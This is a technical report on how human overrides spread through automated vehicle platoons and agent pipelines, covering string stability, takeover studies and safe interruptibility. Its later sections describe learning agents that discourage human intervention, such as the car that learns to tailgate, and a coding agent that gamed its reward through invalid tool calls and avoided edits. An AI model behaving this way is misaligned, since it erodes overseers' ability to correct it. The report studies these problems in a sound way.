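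The proof uses a disturbance that pushes every car, each a little harder than the one ahead. In the middle of the line, every gap changes by the same amount. The cars there all measure the same thing and issue the same command, which moves them equally and corrects none of the gaps. Only cars near the two ends measure anything different, and their data travels just a few cars at each time step. The longer the line, the larger the error in the middle before any useful data arrives. This disturbance is more severe than a single override, but several overrides at once could come closer to it.

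A time gap avoids the problem because it takes into account each car's speed, which differs even when the gaps look the same. Communication allows a shorter time gap. Darbha, Konduri and Pagilla (2018), in *Benefits of V2V Communication for Autonomous and Connected Vehicles*, start from the rule that an ACC car's time gap must be at least twice its actuation lag, the time its engine and brakes take to respond. If the car receives the positions and speeds of r cars ahead, the minimum falls to 4/(1 + r) times the lag. If it also receives their accelerations, the minimum falls to 2/(1 + r) times the lag.

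If cars respond with a lag of half a second, the minimum time gap between them is 1 second with sensors alone. Receiving data from the three cars ahead reduces the minimum to 0.5 seconds, or to 0.25 seconds if the data includes acceleration. The minimum is the same whether a car receives position, speed and acceleration from all r cars ahead or only from the first and the r-th.

Ordinary CACC uses the acceleration of the car directly ahead, which allows a gap of 0.5 seconds for the same lag. For car four, this signal comes from car three, so it doesn't conflict with the override, and car four still tends towards 80 km/h.

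### When influence travels forwards as well

Cars can also react to the car behind, as many human drivers do, and they need only on-board sensors to do it. In a symmetric two-way platoon, each car gives equal weight to the gap in front and the gap behind, much as if springs joined the cars. If someone pulls back steadily on one car, every gap between it and the leader widens by the same amount, while the gaps behind it return to their normal length.

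With Seiler's example controller, a steady backward pull equivalent to 1 m/s² of braking on the tenth follower widens each of the ten gaps ahead of it by 1 metre, so the car drops back 10 metres. The same pull on the first follower moves it back only 1 metre. Seiler and colleagues use this growth along the chain to prove that symmetric two-way control doesn't scale if the controller doesn't strengthen its response while an error persists.

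Barooah and Hespanha (2005) rule out that exception in *Error Amplification and Disturbance Propagation in Vehicle Strings with Decentralized Linear Control*. A controller that builds up its response makes a long enough platoon unstable, so no linear controller solves the problem in a platoon of this kind. They also show that when the leader changes speed, the worst combined spacing error grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of vehicles.

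Other results are more favourable. Stüdli and colleagues report that suitable settings make symmetric two-way platoons string stable under some definitions, though long platoons then take a long time to settle. Farnam and Sarlette point out that such results can depend on the disturbance acting only on the leader, which is rarely true of an override. Giving unequal weights to the vehicles ahead and behind shortens the settling time but can make disturbances grow along the platoon again. Stüdli and colleagues consider equal weights for position and unequal weights for speed a good compromise.

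In the table, two-way control is the only rule under which the override of car three affects a car ahead of it. Car two balances the gap to the leader against the gap to car three, so it slows to 90 km/h even though it has already passed the water and the road ahead is clear. Car three's neighbours still react to it after her takeover, although it no longer reacts to them. This helps to hold the platoon together, and the cars behind her still receive the correction in full.

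### When messages arrive late or not at all

A platoon that relies on radio can drive closer together than one that relies on sensors, so it has more to lose when the radio fails. Vegamoor, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Mobility and Safety Benefits of Connectivity in CACC Vehicle Strings*, calculate the minimum time gap when some messages go missing:

minimum time gap = 2τ / (1 + γ·Kₐ),

where τ is the actuation lag, γ is the share of messages that arrive and Kₐ is the weight that a car gives to the acceleration it receives. With a lag of 0.5 seconds and a weight of 0.4, the minimum is 0.71 seconds if every message arrives and 0.86 seconds if 40% do. If none arrive, it is 1 second, the same as for ACC.

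In a test with six simulated cars, time gaps of 0.75 seconds and 40% reception, the leader braked hard from 90 to 58 km/h. The spacing errors grew along the line, although the gap would have been long enough to prevent this with perfect reception. The formula describes the average over many runs, so an unlucky burst of losses could cause larger errors.

Much depends on what a car does when a message is missing. In Vegamoor's model, the car treats the missing acceleration value as zero and relies on its sensors for that moment. *A Simulation Framework with Guaranteed Error Bounds for Safety and Fuel-Efficiency Analysis* assumes that the car keeps using the last value it received.

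If the car ahead starts to brake during an outage, the car behind keeps using a value from before the braking. According to the 2025 paper on this framework, this may lead to a collision. An outage is especially bad during an override because the old value reflects what the automation was doing before the driver stepped in.

Random noise in the messages seems to matter much less than losing them. Vargas, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *On stochastic string stability with applications to platooning over additive noise channels*, find that noise leaves the condition for string stability essentially unchanged. Delay affects that condition, and *Benefits of V2V communication in connected and autonomous vehicles* (2024) derives a minimum time gap that depends on the delay. *Expected String Stability of Human-Led Vehicle Platoons under Stochastic Communication Delays* (2026) models random delays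 in cars behind a human-driven car, where cars four to eight also are after the takeover.

Using more senders makes these problems more likely. In their tests with small robots, Dutta and colleagues saw more losses and longer delays once more than three vehicles shared the network. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (2026) notes that messages from a distant leader go missing more often than those from the car directly ahead. Its design therefore uses only messages from the car ahead, even though this may reduce string stability. To limit this effect, the cars pass a count back along the line, and a car whose count exceeds the maximum platoon length switches from a constant distance to a time gap, which splits the platoon.

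If the radio fails completely, a CACC car can switch to ACC, but the switch creates its own disturbance. With Vegamoor's figures, a car with a 0.75-second gap has to widen it to at least 1 second, which at 100 km/h means dropping back about 7 metres. If all seven followers in the motorway platoon lose contact at once, each has to widen its gap by that much, so the last car has to drop back nearly 50 metres. Until the gaps have opened, the cars are too close together for their sensors alone to stop a driver's braking from growing along the line.

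## What happens behind a vehicle when its driver takes over?

A driver who switches off adaptive cruise control usually slows down, by 10 to 20 km/h in one motorway study. In simulations, this slowdown grows as it passes back through a line of human drivers. How much it grows on real roads is still unknown, because the main studies done there recorded the car whose driver took over and the car in front of it, but not the cars behind.

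### Takeovers in a driving simulator

Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles*, studied voluntary takeovers, in which the driver takes control without a prompt from the car. In a simulator at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, 48 participants followed another vehicle along a two-lane highway with roadworks in the left lane. The vehicle ahead slowed down and sped up on a fixed schedule. Each participant completed three drives of about three minutes each, one manual, one with an aggressive automated driving style and one with a conservative automated style. A button on the steering wheel switched the automation on and off. Participants had to imagine they were driving to a meeting, and they earned a cash bonus for arriving within three minutes without crashing or speeding. Some may therefore have taken over just because the automation seemed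 too slow.

Zhong and colleagues count 34 takeovers in 48 automated scenarios (71%), 19 in the conservative setting and 15 in the aggressive one. The 71% rate may not be reliable, because 48 participants with two automated drives each would make 96 scenarios, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The team analysed 29 of the takeovers, leaving out four that involved lane changes and one that came right at the start.

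In the paper's examples, the car's speed dropped sharply when the driver took control, whichever driving style the automation used. The change was most pronounced when the car was speeding up again after the slowdown ahead. Many takeovers happened in this phase, between 30 and 50 seconds into the drive. A takeover at this point slows the cars behind again while they are recovering from the first slowdown.

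### Five simulated followers

The simulator had no real traffic behind the participant, so Zhong and colleagues added five simulated human-driven cars. Each follower used one of four standard car-following models, chosen at random, with settings that reproduce recorded traffic on US highways. The line started at a steady 26.2 m/s (94 km/h). The team ran the simulation 3,000 times with the takeovers and 3,000 times without. The vehicle ahead slowed down in both sets, so any difference between them comes from the takeovers.

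They measured the disturbance at each car by its squared speed error:

Qᵢ = ∫ (vᵢ(t) − v₀)² dt

Here vᵢ is the speed of car i and v₀ is the steady starting speed. Squaring the speed difference makes slowdowns and speed-ups count equally and gives deep dips extra weight. Q is 100 for a car that drives 5 m/s below v₀ for four seconds, or 10 m/s below it for one second. If every car repeats the dip of the car ahead but makes it a fifth deeper, as in the bad platoon in the motorway example, Q rises by 44% from each car to the next, because 1.2² is 1.44.

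When the driver took over, Q was much larger at the automated car and rose much faster through the five followers than it did without a takeover. Zhong and colleagues show this in a graph but don't give a number for the growth.

Q can grow faster along the chain without a higher gain. If Q rises by 44% per car, a score of 100 increases by 44 at the next car, while a score of 300 increases by 132. A takeover that only made the first dip bigger would therefore produce a steeper curve, even if the followers responded to it as they do to any other disturbance.

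Q also counts corrections as disturbances. In the motorway example, the scores of the cars behind car three would keep rising while they drove at the right new speed, because Q compares their speed with the old one. This matters less in the simulator study, where nothing on the road required a lasting change of speed.

### What if the cars behind damp disturbances?

The five followers stand in for human drivers, whom Zhong and colleagues call "notoriously string unstable", meaning that a line of them amplifies disturbances. A line that amplifies every disturbance will also amplify one caused by a takeover. The simulation therefore shows what happens when a takeover disturbs an unstable line, but it can't show that takeovers spread this way through every line of cars.

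In a line that damps disturbances, braking can instead weaken as it passes from car to car. *Including Follower Dynamics in Beaconing for Platooning Safety* (2025) simulates eight cars under a CACC controller that is string stable in normal conditions. When the car directly behind the leader brakes, each car behind it slows more gently than the one ahead. The braking is scripted, not done by a human, but it starts behind the leader, as most takeovers in a platoon would.

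Researchers also disagree about whether human drivers amplify disturbances at all. For *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) recorded 25 people driving in a line in Hefei, China, behind a leader that averaged about 39 km/h. Small changes in speed died out, and no stop-and-go wave formed. When the team simulated a line of ACC cars with the values that Gunter's team had fitted to commercial systems, similar changes grew into six bands of slow traffic.

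Zhou and colleagues suggest that people damp disturbances because they don't keep a constant time gap. Above a certain speed, the largest gaps drivers leave grow much faster than in proportion to speed, and the extra space absorbs light braking by the car ahead. Recordings of 22 commercial ACC systems showed no such change. However, the line of ACC vehicles was only simulated, and the human drivers' trajectories come from one selected run. Human drivers have produced waves in other experiments, such as those on circular tracks.

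Speed may explain part of the disagreement. Lyu and colleagues calculated that disturbances grow strongly at low speed behind both human and automated followers. At higher speeds, growth was weak, and automated followers amplified disturbances more often than human ones. By their estimates, the disturbance from a takeover at 26 m/s, the speed in Zhong's simulation, would barely grow over five cars unless it slowed the line to the low speeds where growth is strong.

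A takeover also changes how the car responds to disturbances from further ahead. In the simulations in *Human-Machine Shared Control Approach for the Takeover of CACC* (2024), a platoon damped swings in the gaps between cars only while the human's share of control stayed below 32.7%. When the driver of car three takes over completely, her share is 100%, and any later disturbance from the leader may grow as it passes through her car.

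### Why drivers take over

To predict when a driver will step in, Zhong and colleagues use an evidence-accumulation model that Kamaraj and Lee proposed in 2022. The driver's distrust, E, builds up as the automation drives differently from how the driver would. In steps of a tenth of a second, it changes as follows:

E(t) = E(t−1) + d·U(t) + 0.1·ε(t)

U is the mismatch between the automation and the driver, d is how fast this driver's distrust builds, and ε is random noise. The driver takes over when E reaches a personal threshold. The mismatch is a weighted average of three quantities, each scaled from 0 to 1: how far the automation's gap is from the one the driver prefers, how far its speed relative to the car ahead is from the driver's preference, and how late the driver expects to arrive.

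Suppose a driver has an initial distrust of 5, a takeover threshold of 50 and a rate d of 1. At a steady mismatch of 0.3, her distrust rises by 3 per second and she takes over after about 15 seconds. Halving the mismatch delays the takeover to about 30 seconds.

The equation has no term that lets distrust fade, so any mismatch in driving style, however small, eventually leads the driver to take over. That may be acceptable for a three-minute drive, but it seems implausible for a two-hour one. The model also stops at the first takeover and assumes that the driver never switches the automation back on.

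To fit the model, the team drew random values for each driver's settings, simulated the takeover and kept the values that gave roughly the observed time. Drivers with a high threshold also tended to have a high rate d. This correlation may not reveal much about drivers, because doubling both values barely changes the takeover time. For the same reason, takeover times alone can hardly distinguish a patient driver from one who notices less.

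Road data give the general idea some support. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers, about two-thirds of them from systems fitted by the car's manufacturer. They looked at looming, which is the closing speed divided by the gap. A car closing at 5 m/s on another 25 metres ahead has a looming value of 0.2 per second. They used the way people braked after takeovers to derive a rule for how a human driver would have handled the seconds before the takeover.

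Takeovers became more likely when the automation let looming rise above the value this rule predicted. Each 0.01 per second above that value raised by about 20% the odds that the system would disengage in the next quarter of a second. Adding this mismatch to a model that already included closing speed and looming improved its predictions only slightly, from 0.756 to 0.765 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Drivers may react mostly to the danger they see and only slightly to the difference between the automation's driving and their own.

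### A controller that gives drivers less reason to step in

If mismatch causes takeovers, an automated car can prevent some of them by driving more like its driver. Zhong and colleagues trained a controller to do this by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to increase its reward. They penalised it for mismatch, collisions and speeding. They also penalised it for a high gain between the car ahead and the automated car, and between the automated car and the car behind.

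Copying the driver conflicts with damping disturbances, because a car that copies its driver perfectly also copies the driver's habit of amplifying them. If the car damps disturbances perfectly instead, it may feel wrong to the driver.

In 2,000 test runs, the new controller led to over 12% fewer takeovers than the simulator's original controller, and 30% fewer than a controller fitted to data from real automated vehicles. The disturbances behind the car were also smaller. In one example, the simulated driver took over after 24 seconds with the controller fitted to real vehicles and after 47 seconds with the original one, but never with the new one. In another, the driver took over from all three, but with the new controller the transition was smoother and the disturbance didn't grow as it spread to the vehicles behind.

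The drivers in these tests were also simulated, and they took over according to the same accumulation model that the controller had learned to satisfy. The reductions of 12% and 30% therefore depend on how well that model describes people. The tests did not cover drivers who take over for reasons outside the model, such as wanting to change lanes or seeing brake lights four cars ahead.

### Takeovers on real roads

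The best evidence on the size of the initial slowdown comes from a motorway near Munich. In *Adaptations in driver behaviour characteristics during control transitions* (2020), Varotto, Farah and colleagues had 23 BMW employees drive a car with adaptive cruise control (ACC) in rush-hour traffic in 2015. Over about 817 km, the drivers took control 326 times on their own initiative, or once every 2.5 km. In 207 cases they pressed the accelerator, and ACC resumed when they released it. In the other 119 cases, or once every 7 km, they switched ACC off. Zhong and colleagues quote a similar rate from an earlier study, one voluntary takeover about every four miles (6.4 km).

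The table shows the average change in speed after drivers switched ACC off.

| Traffic | Speed at the takeover | Speed once it had settled | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 126 km/h | 105 km/h | 8 seconds |
| Medium | 102 km/h | 83 km/h | 9 seconds |
| Dense | 44 km/h | 34 km/h | 4 seconds |

When drivers took over by pressing the accelerator, their speed rose by only 1 to 7 km/h. Takeovers that slow the car are less common but change its speed much more.

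Some of the slowing would have happened anyway. In light traffic, the car was going about 14 km/h faster than the car ahead when the driver switched ACC off, so ACC would soon have had to slow the car too. Varotto and colleagues have no matching drives without a takeover for comparison, but Zhong's simulations provide them.

Two drivers braked harder during takeovers than when driving manually at similar gaps and closing speeds. One averaged 1.15 m/s² during takeovers and 0.18 m/s² in manual driving, and the other averaged 0.72 and 0.20 m/s². This suggests that a takeover adds braking that the traffic doesn't require, but the comparison rests on only 17 and 7 observations. One possible reason for the extra braking is that pressing the brake pedal also turns off the automation. Drivers used the pedal in 100 of the 119 cases and the button in the other 19.

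Many of these takeovers were short. Ten seconds later, ACC was on again in 29% of cases.

*Driver behavior analysis during ACC activation and deactivation* (Pauwelussen and Feenstra, 2010), an earlier field test, found that the gap to the car in front shrank after drivers braked to switch ACC off. According to Varotto and colleagues, the average time gap in this line of research fell from 1.79 to 1.40 seconds. A driver who accepts a shorter gap can brake less, so the cars behind slow down less, but she has less margin when the car ahead brakes again.

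These studies did not measure how the cars behind responded, so their response has to be calculated. Suppose the whole 19 km/h drop in medium traffic is a disturbance and five cars follow, as in the motorway example. If the disturbance grows by 23% per car, as it did in Gunter's road test, the fifth car slows by 53 km/h. If it grows by 1% per car, roughly the rate implied by Lyu's worst cases, the fifth car slows by 20 km/h. If it shrinks by 20% per car (a gain of 0.8), the fifth car slows by only 6 km/h. In this example, how much the following cars amplify or damp the disturbance matters far more than any plausible change in how hard the first driver brakes.

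In *Traffic flow impacts of adaptive cruise control deactivation and (Re)activation*, Klunder, Li and Minderhoud (2009) simulated the combined effect of many takeovers, modelling drivers on data from a 2006 field test in the Netherlands. ACC let more traffic through if it stayed on all the time, but less if drivers could switch it on and off. These results predate ACC systems that work in stop-and-go traffic, which drivers have less need to switch off in a jam.

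### Truck platoons

Professional drivers in a German trial took over far less often. Deutsche Bahn's *EDDI* (2019) describes how the truck maker MAN and the freight company DB Schenker ran two electronically linked trucks between Munich and Nuremberg in 2018, usually about 15 metres apart. Ten drivers covered 35,000 km. They had to override the system about once every 2,000 km, according to MAN Truck & Bus's *Platooning in the logistics industry*, which works out to 17 or 18 overrides in the whole trial.

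The trial's rules removed many of the usual reasons to take over. The trucks travelled at night, on dry roads and at no more than 80 km/h, and their permit required them to separate before junctions, roadworks, steep slopes and dense traffic. On an average run, with 73 km of linked driving, the trucks separated four times as planned and twice because of radio link problems. Vehicles cutting in between them caused less than one separation per run. Radio link problems broke up the platoon dozens of times as often as drivers overrode it.

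Each separation used about 0.1 litres of extra fuel. In a quarter of the runs, the drivers kept following more closely than usual after the trucks had separated, for 12 minutes on average, before returning towards the legal minimum of 50 metres. During those minutes, they were relying on human reaction times at a distance that had felt safe under automatic control.

With only two trucks, this platoon had a single handoff, so it could not have shown whether a disturbance grows along a chain.

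### Takeovers that prevent a crash

Some of the takeovers on real roads were urgent. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical cases, less than 5% of the takeovers they collected. In 43% of them, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead, and in 11% another vehicle had suddenly cut in. In the rapid-closing cases, half the drivers braked at more than 3.3 m/s² and 17% at more than 5 m/s². Braking this hard disturbs the traffic behind far more than a takeover prompted by mild discomfort, but without it the car may crash, which would also stop the cars behind.

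A rough calculation can help separate the two kinds. If the car ahead keeps its speed, the braking needed to avoid hitting it is the closing speed squared, divided by twice the gap. A car closing at 10 m/s on another 30 metres ahead needs to brake at 1.7 m/s², well within the 3 m/s² that the ACC in the Munich study could deliver. At 15 m/s it needs 3.75 m/s², so only the driver or an emergency braking system can prevent the crash.

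This calculation is much easier to make afterwards than while driving, because the driver doesn't know whether the automation will brake. In about 30% of Wang and Zhou's rapid-closing cases, the vehicle ahead was visible on video but missing, late or inconsistent in the car's recorded data. A driver is right to brake in such a situation, even if the system would have handled it.

The danger can keep growing briefly after a driver takes over. In 78.5% of 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the one ahead, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the system disengaged than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

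Zhong and colleagues want to reduce only unnecessary takeovers and accept that safety comes first. But their model has no separate term for danger, so a controller that keeps distrust low might also delay a necessary takeover. Under the braking rule that Wang and Zhou fitted, a driver who waits until the gap has halved, at the same speed and closing speed, brakes about 2.3 times as hard. So an early takeover that looks unnecessary can cause less disturbance than a necessary one a few seconds later.

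## Can one override lead to more overrides, or teach other agents to avoid them?

One override can cause another. In the road test by Gunter and colleagues, a growing slowdown forced the last driver to take over. People also step in more often when they can't see what the automation is doing, and agents that share a supervisor can delay one another's requests for help. Agents that keep learning can learn behaviour that makes people afraid to override them.

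### From one takeover to five

In the bad motorway platoon, with a gain of 1.2, the driver of car three dips 10 km/h below her new speed of 80 km/h. Suppose each driver behind her leaves the automation on unless their car dips by more than 22 km/h. Cars four to eight dip by 12, 14.4, 17.3, 20.7 and 24.9 km/h. Only the driver of car eight takes over, so the first override has led to a second.

The limit is first crossed k cars behind the original override, where k is the smallest whole number above

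ln(limit / first dip) / ln(gain).

Here that is ln 2.2 / ln 1.2 = 4.3, so the fifth car is the first to cross the limit. At a gain of 1.23, as in Gunter's line, it would be the fourth car, and at 1.01 the eightieth. In a longer line, every car behind the eighth would cross the limit too.

A gain below 1 doesn't rule out a chain of overrides, because a driver who takes over may brake harder than the automation would have. Suppose each car's automation makes the dip a fifth smaller, but the driver of car three brakes to 50 km/h, a dip of 30 km/h. Car four dips by 24 km/h, then its driver takes over and slows by another 5 km/h, making the dip 29 km/h. Car five dips by 23.2 km/h, and its driver does the same, as do the drivers of cars six and seven. Car eight dips by 21.6 km/h, just under the limit, so its driver doesn't take over and the chain ends after five overrides. If each driver had slowed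 by an extra 10 km/h, the takeovers would have continued however long the line was.

These numbers are illustrative, and real drivers don't share one sharp limit. If distrust builds up over time, as in the evidence-accumulation model, several small dips could have the same effect as a large one. But the proofs of string stability don't cover lines like the one in this example, where a disturbance can switch a controller off, because they assume that the same controllers stay in charge throughout.

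In a pipeline, the limit might be a timeout. If the newsletter's editor holds the revenue table for 40 minutes and the next agent times out after 30, someone has to restart that agent as well.

### Drivers who can't see the platoon's state

People sometimes override an automated agent when nothing is wrong. Hager, Sabry and colleagues (2026), in *In-Vehicle Human–Machine Interface to Support Drivers in Conditionally Automated Platooning*, tested whether a simple display prevents such overrides. The display showed whether the car was connected to the platoon and its distance in metres from the car ahead.

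Fifty people sat in a simulator on a moving platform. Their car followed an automated leader at 80 km/h with a gap of 10 metres, and they could take over at any time. At a random point the leader braked at 2, 4 or 6 m/s² and the link between the cars broke at the same moment, so the participant had to respond. Each person experienced all three braking levels with and without the display, and the team analysed 293 of the 300 trials.

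Before the leader braked, participants intervened about 1.1 times per trial with the display and 1.8 times without it. After adjusting for trial order and differences between people, the team estimated that the rate was 80% higher without the display (95% confidence interval: 33% to 145%).

Hager and colleagues infer that the display would make a platoon more string stable, because each intervention disturbs the cars behind. This is plausible, but the simulated platoon had only one follower, so the study could not measure effects on cars behind it. The team also counted interventions without measuring how much each one slowed the car, and a few hard interventions could disturb a platoon more than many light ones.

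However, participants crashed more often with the display, in 56 of 145 trials (39%) compared with 32 of 148 (22%) without it. The difference was not statistically significant. In the adjusted model, the odds of a crash were about 1.7 times as high with the display, with a confidence interval of 0.9 to 3.1. Trial order strongly affected collisions and was linked to which condition participants experienced first, so practice may explain part of the difference.

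If the difference is real, the interventions may explain it. A driver who takes over to open the gap disturbs the platoon but has more room when the leader brakes. At 80 km/h a car covers 10 metres in 0.45 seconds, and drivers in the 1950s measurements needed about 1.5 seconds to respond. With the display, more participants may have trusted the automation and still been 10 metres behind when the link broke.

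The reaction times showed no significant difference, but they can't settle this because the team compared them only in trials where the car was at least two seconds behind the leader, which is 44 metres at 80 km/h. That excludes anyone still at the 10-metre gap.

A chain with fewer overrides isn't necessarily safer. Overrides can fall because an agent improves. Anthropic found that between August and December 2025, its staff went from 5.4 interventions per Claude Code session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But overrides also fall when people stop watching. Among actions that Anthropic's models took through its public interface, 87% of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. A count of overrides is informative only alongside a count of failures, such as collisions or errors that reached a customer.

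### The car that learned to tailgate

Overrides can also become rarer because they have become dangerous. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two cars on a road too narrow for overtaking. Adam rides in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Both cars keep learning from experience. They earn a reward for reaching their destination quickly and a penalty for driving too close to the car ahead, so at first they learn to drive fast and far apart.

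Adam often takes control to brake, which slows both cars. But he doesn't brake when Bob's car is right behind him, because he is afraid of a collision. Bob never overrides his own car.

Suppose Bob's car earns 10 points a minute at full speed and loses 1 point a minute when it tailgates. Without overrides, it earns 10 points at a safe distance and 9 when it tailgates, so it keeps its distance. Now suppose Adam's braking reduces its score by an average of 3 points a minute, but only when Bob's car keeps a safe distance. The car then earns 7 points at a safe distance and still earns 9 when it tailgates, so it learns to tailgate.

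Adam's car still obeys him, but he no longer dares to use the brake, so he can't slow down safely when it snows. The rewards alone are enough to make Bob's car behave as it does, without any model of Adam's fear or plan to exploit it. Adam's overrides become less frequent, which would look like an improvement to anyone counting them.

El Mhamdi and colleagues add that Adam could do this on purpose, timing his braking so that Bob's car learns to drive dangerously. The cars are a thought experiment, and the paper's results are proofs about learning algorithms.

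### Learning that leaves overrides out

A property called safe interruptibility would prevent this. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) defines it for a single agent. In the paper, an interruption is an override that temporarily makes the agent follow a prescribed behaviour. An agent is safely interruptible if people can interrupt it during training and it still learns the behaviour that would be best if the interruptions stopped. Such an agent obeys each override but doesn't learn to avoid or seek overrides.

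Some common algorithms already have this property. In Q-learning, an agent keeps a table of Q-values, each an estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in state x. After each step it updates one entry:

new Q(x, a) = (1 − α)·Q(x, a) + α·(r + γ·max Q(y, a′))

Here r is the reward just received, y is the next state, α sets how fast the agent learns and γ sets how much future rewards count. The maximum is over every action a′ the agent could take next, so the estimate is calculated as if the agent will be free to choose the best one, even if a person is about to override it. A related algorithm, Sarsa, uses the action that actually comes next, which a person may have imposed. Overrides then affect its estimates, but Orseau and Armstrong show that a small change to the algorithm prevents this.

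An agent that ignores the possibility of being overridden may earn less reward. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) argues that ignoring this possibility can be an advantage, because the agent keeps openly doing what its reward encourages, so its supervisor can see that the reward is wrong.

Giving each car such an algorithm doesn't solve Adam's problem, because nobody overrides Bob's car, which learns from overrides of another agent. The single-agent definition is also hard to apply, since the best behaviour for Bob's car depends on what Adam's car does, and agents that learn in groups often never settle on a best behaviour.

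El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define dynamic safe interruptibility, which applies to each step of learning instead of the final result. It has two conditions. Agents must keep trying every action in every state, however often people interrupt them. And what an agent learns from a step must not depend on the interruptions:

P(next Q-values | current Q-values, state, action, θ) = P(next Q-values | current Q-values, state, action)

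θ is the probability that an agent obeys when someone tries to interrupt it. This probability should approach 1 over time.

This guarantee is limited because overrides still affect which situations the agents meet most often. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that if the group could settle into more than one stable pattern of behaviour, overrides can influence which one it settles into.

### What each agent can observe

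Whether a group of agents meets the condition on learning depends on what the agents can observe. A joint action learner observes what every agent did and keeps a separate value for each combination of actions. Bob's car would have one value for keeping its distance while Adam's car brakes and another for keeping its distance while Adam's car drives on. Adam's overrides change how often each combination occurs, but not the reward that follows it. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that joint action learners satisfy dynamic safe interruptibility if they use an update rule like Q-learning's and explore enough.

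Tracking combinations of actions for eight cars with five possible actions each takes 390,625 values per state instead of five. Bob's car also has to choose its action before it sees Adam's. If it predicts Adam's behaviour from past experience, the prediction will reflect his overrides, and the car may still tailgate. El Mhamdi and colleagues note that the definition would have to cover such predictions too.

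Independent learners keep values only for their own actions, so they can't tell why the same action pays off one day and not the next. The proof that they fail uses a simple game. Agents A and B each choose 0 or 1, and both earn a point if their choices match. A's operator sometimes forces it to play 0, and B's operator sometimes forces it to play 1. B currently prefers 1, so when A plays 0, the two match only if B happens to be trying something at random and its operator doesn't override it. The probability is

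(ε/2)·(1 − θ),

where ε is the share of moves that B makes at random. If ε is 0.2, playing 0 pays off for A 10% of the time without overrides, 5% of the time if B obeys half of them and 1% if it obeys 90%. A learns that 0 is a bad choice, although the cause is B's operator.

The fix is to send every agent a flag after each step showing whether any agent in the group was interrupted. All the agents then delete the interrupted steps from the experience they learn from. In the game, playing 0 again earns a reward 10% of the time, whatever θ is. Bob's car would ignore the moments when Adam was braking by hand, and would learn that keeping a safe distance is worth 10 points and tailgating 9.

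Pruning interrupted steps from an agent's records only works if the decision to interrupt doesn't depend on how the step turned out. Suppose a driver takes over only once her car has begun to skid. If the car deletes those moments, its records contain no skids, and it learns that taking bends fast is safe. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives an example where deletion makes the agent prefer an action that gets it interrupted more often.

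This assumption fails for many real overrides. The newsletter's editor, for example, corrects the table because he has seen a wrong figure in it. Deleting that episode would remove from the agent's experience both the mistake and a correction it could have learned from.

### Which agents of 2026 learn from overrides?

The proofs assume finitely many states and actions, a full view of the state, bounded rewards, endless exploration and values stored in a table. Agents built on language models use neural networks instead of a table, so the proofs don't cover them. El Mhamdi and colleagues leave neural networks to future work and warn that a network may overfit the states that interruptions push agents into. But the hazard in the story of Adam and Bob requires only that an agent's behaviour change in response to experience that includes other agents' overrides.

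Many deployed agents don't change in this way. *Agent Gym* (2026) describes the behaviour of language-model agents in production as frozen at deployment. A frozen agent can respond to an override during a task, but it carries nothing from that override into the next task unless it has a memory.

Other agents keep training after deployment. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the software company Cursor turns users' responses to its coding agent, Composer, into rewards and releases a retrained version as often as every five hours. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) trains personal agents on their users' corrections and repeated requests while the agents are in use, and *Sleep-Time Training* (2026) uses idle periods to update a model's weights with experience from deployment.

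Pruning can teach an agent to avoid penalties, as it did in Composer's training. The team at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls. Composer then learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail a task, because they carried no penalty. The team fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed the drop in edits and changed the reward. El Mhamdi's proof assumes that only people decide which steps to flag, which rules out this kind of behaviour.

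Memory can carry the effects of an override from one agent to another without retraining. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, agents at Netflix carry over corrections that a person made during an earlier conversation. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced a scheduled process called dreaming, which reviews past sessions, looks for patterns and shares what it finds across agents. Developers can let it update the agents' memory automatically or review the changes first.

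Suppose the newsletter's editor stops the pipeline whenever the second agent marks a figure as uncertain. A review of past sessions might show that issues with fewer marks go out sooner, and the agents might then mark fewer figures. The editor would step in less often, for the same reason as Adam. No one seems to have published measurements of such an effect in a pipeline.

Developers of these systems want agents to learn from corrections, but safe interruptibility requires agents to learn as if the overrides had never happened. The two aims are compatible only if an agent can learn what was wrong with the figure without learning what makes the editor step in.

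More recent work has broadened the meaning of interruptibility. Nath and Krishnaswamy (2025), in *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration*, call a language-model agent safely interruptible if it accepts helpful suggestions and resists misleading ones. They argue that standard training tends to make agents ignore even well-meant interventions, though in their framework the interventions come from another AI agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility as people's ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions through means the agent cannot tamper with. An agent could meet that definition and still learn, like Bob's car, to make people reluctant to use that ability.

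### When many agents share a few supervisors

Agents that never exchange data can still affect one another if they depend on the same people. While a supervisor deals with one agent, the others have to wait or carry on without her.

This happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm it is safe to go. Confirmations take up the same workers' time as overrides, although they aren't overrides themselves, since the worker may change nothing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delayed responses added to congestion.

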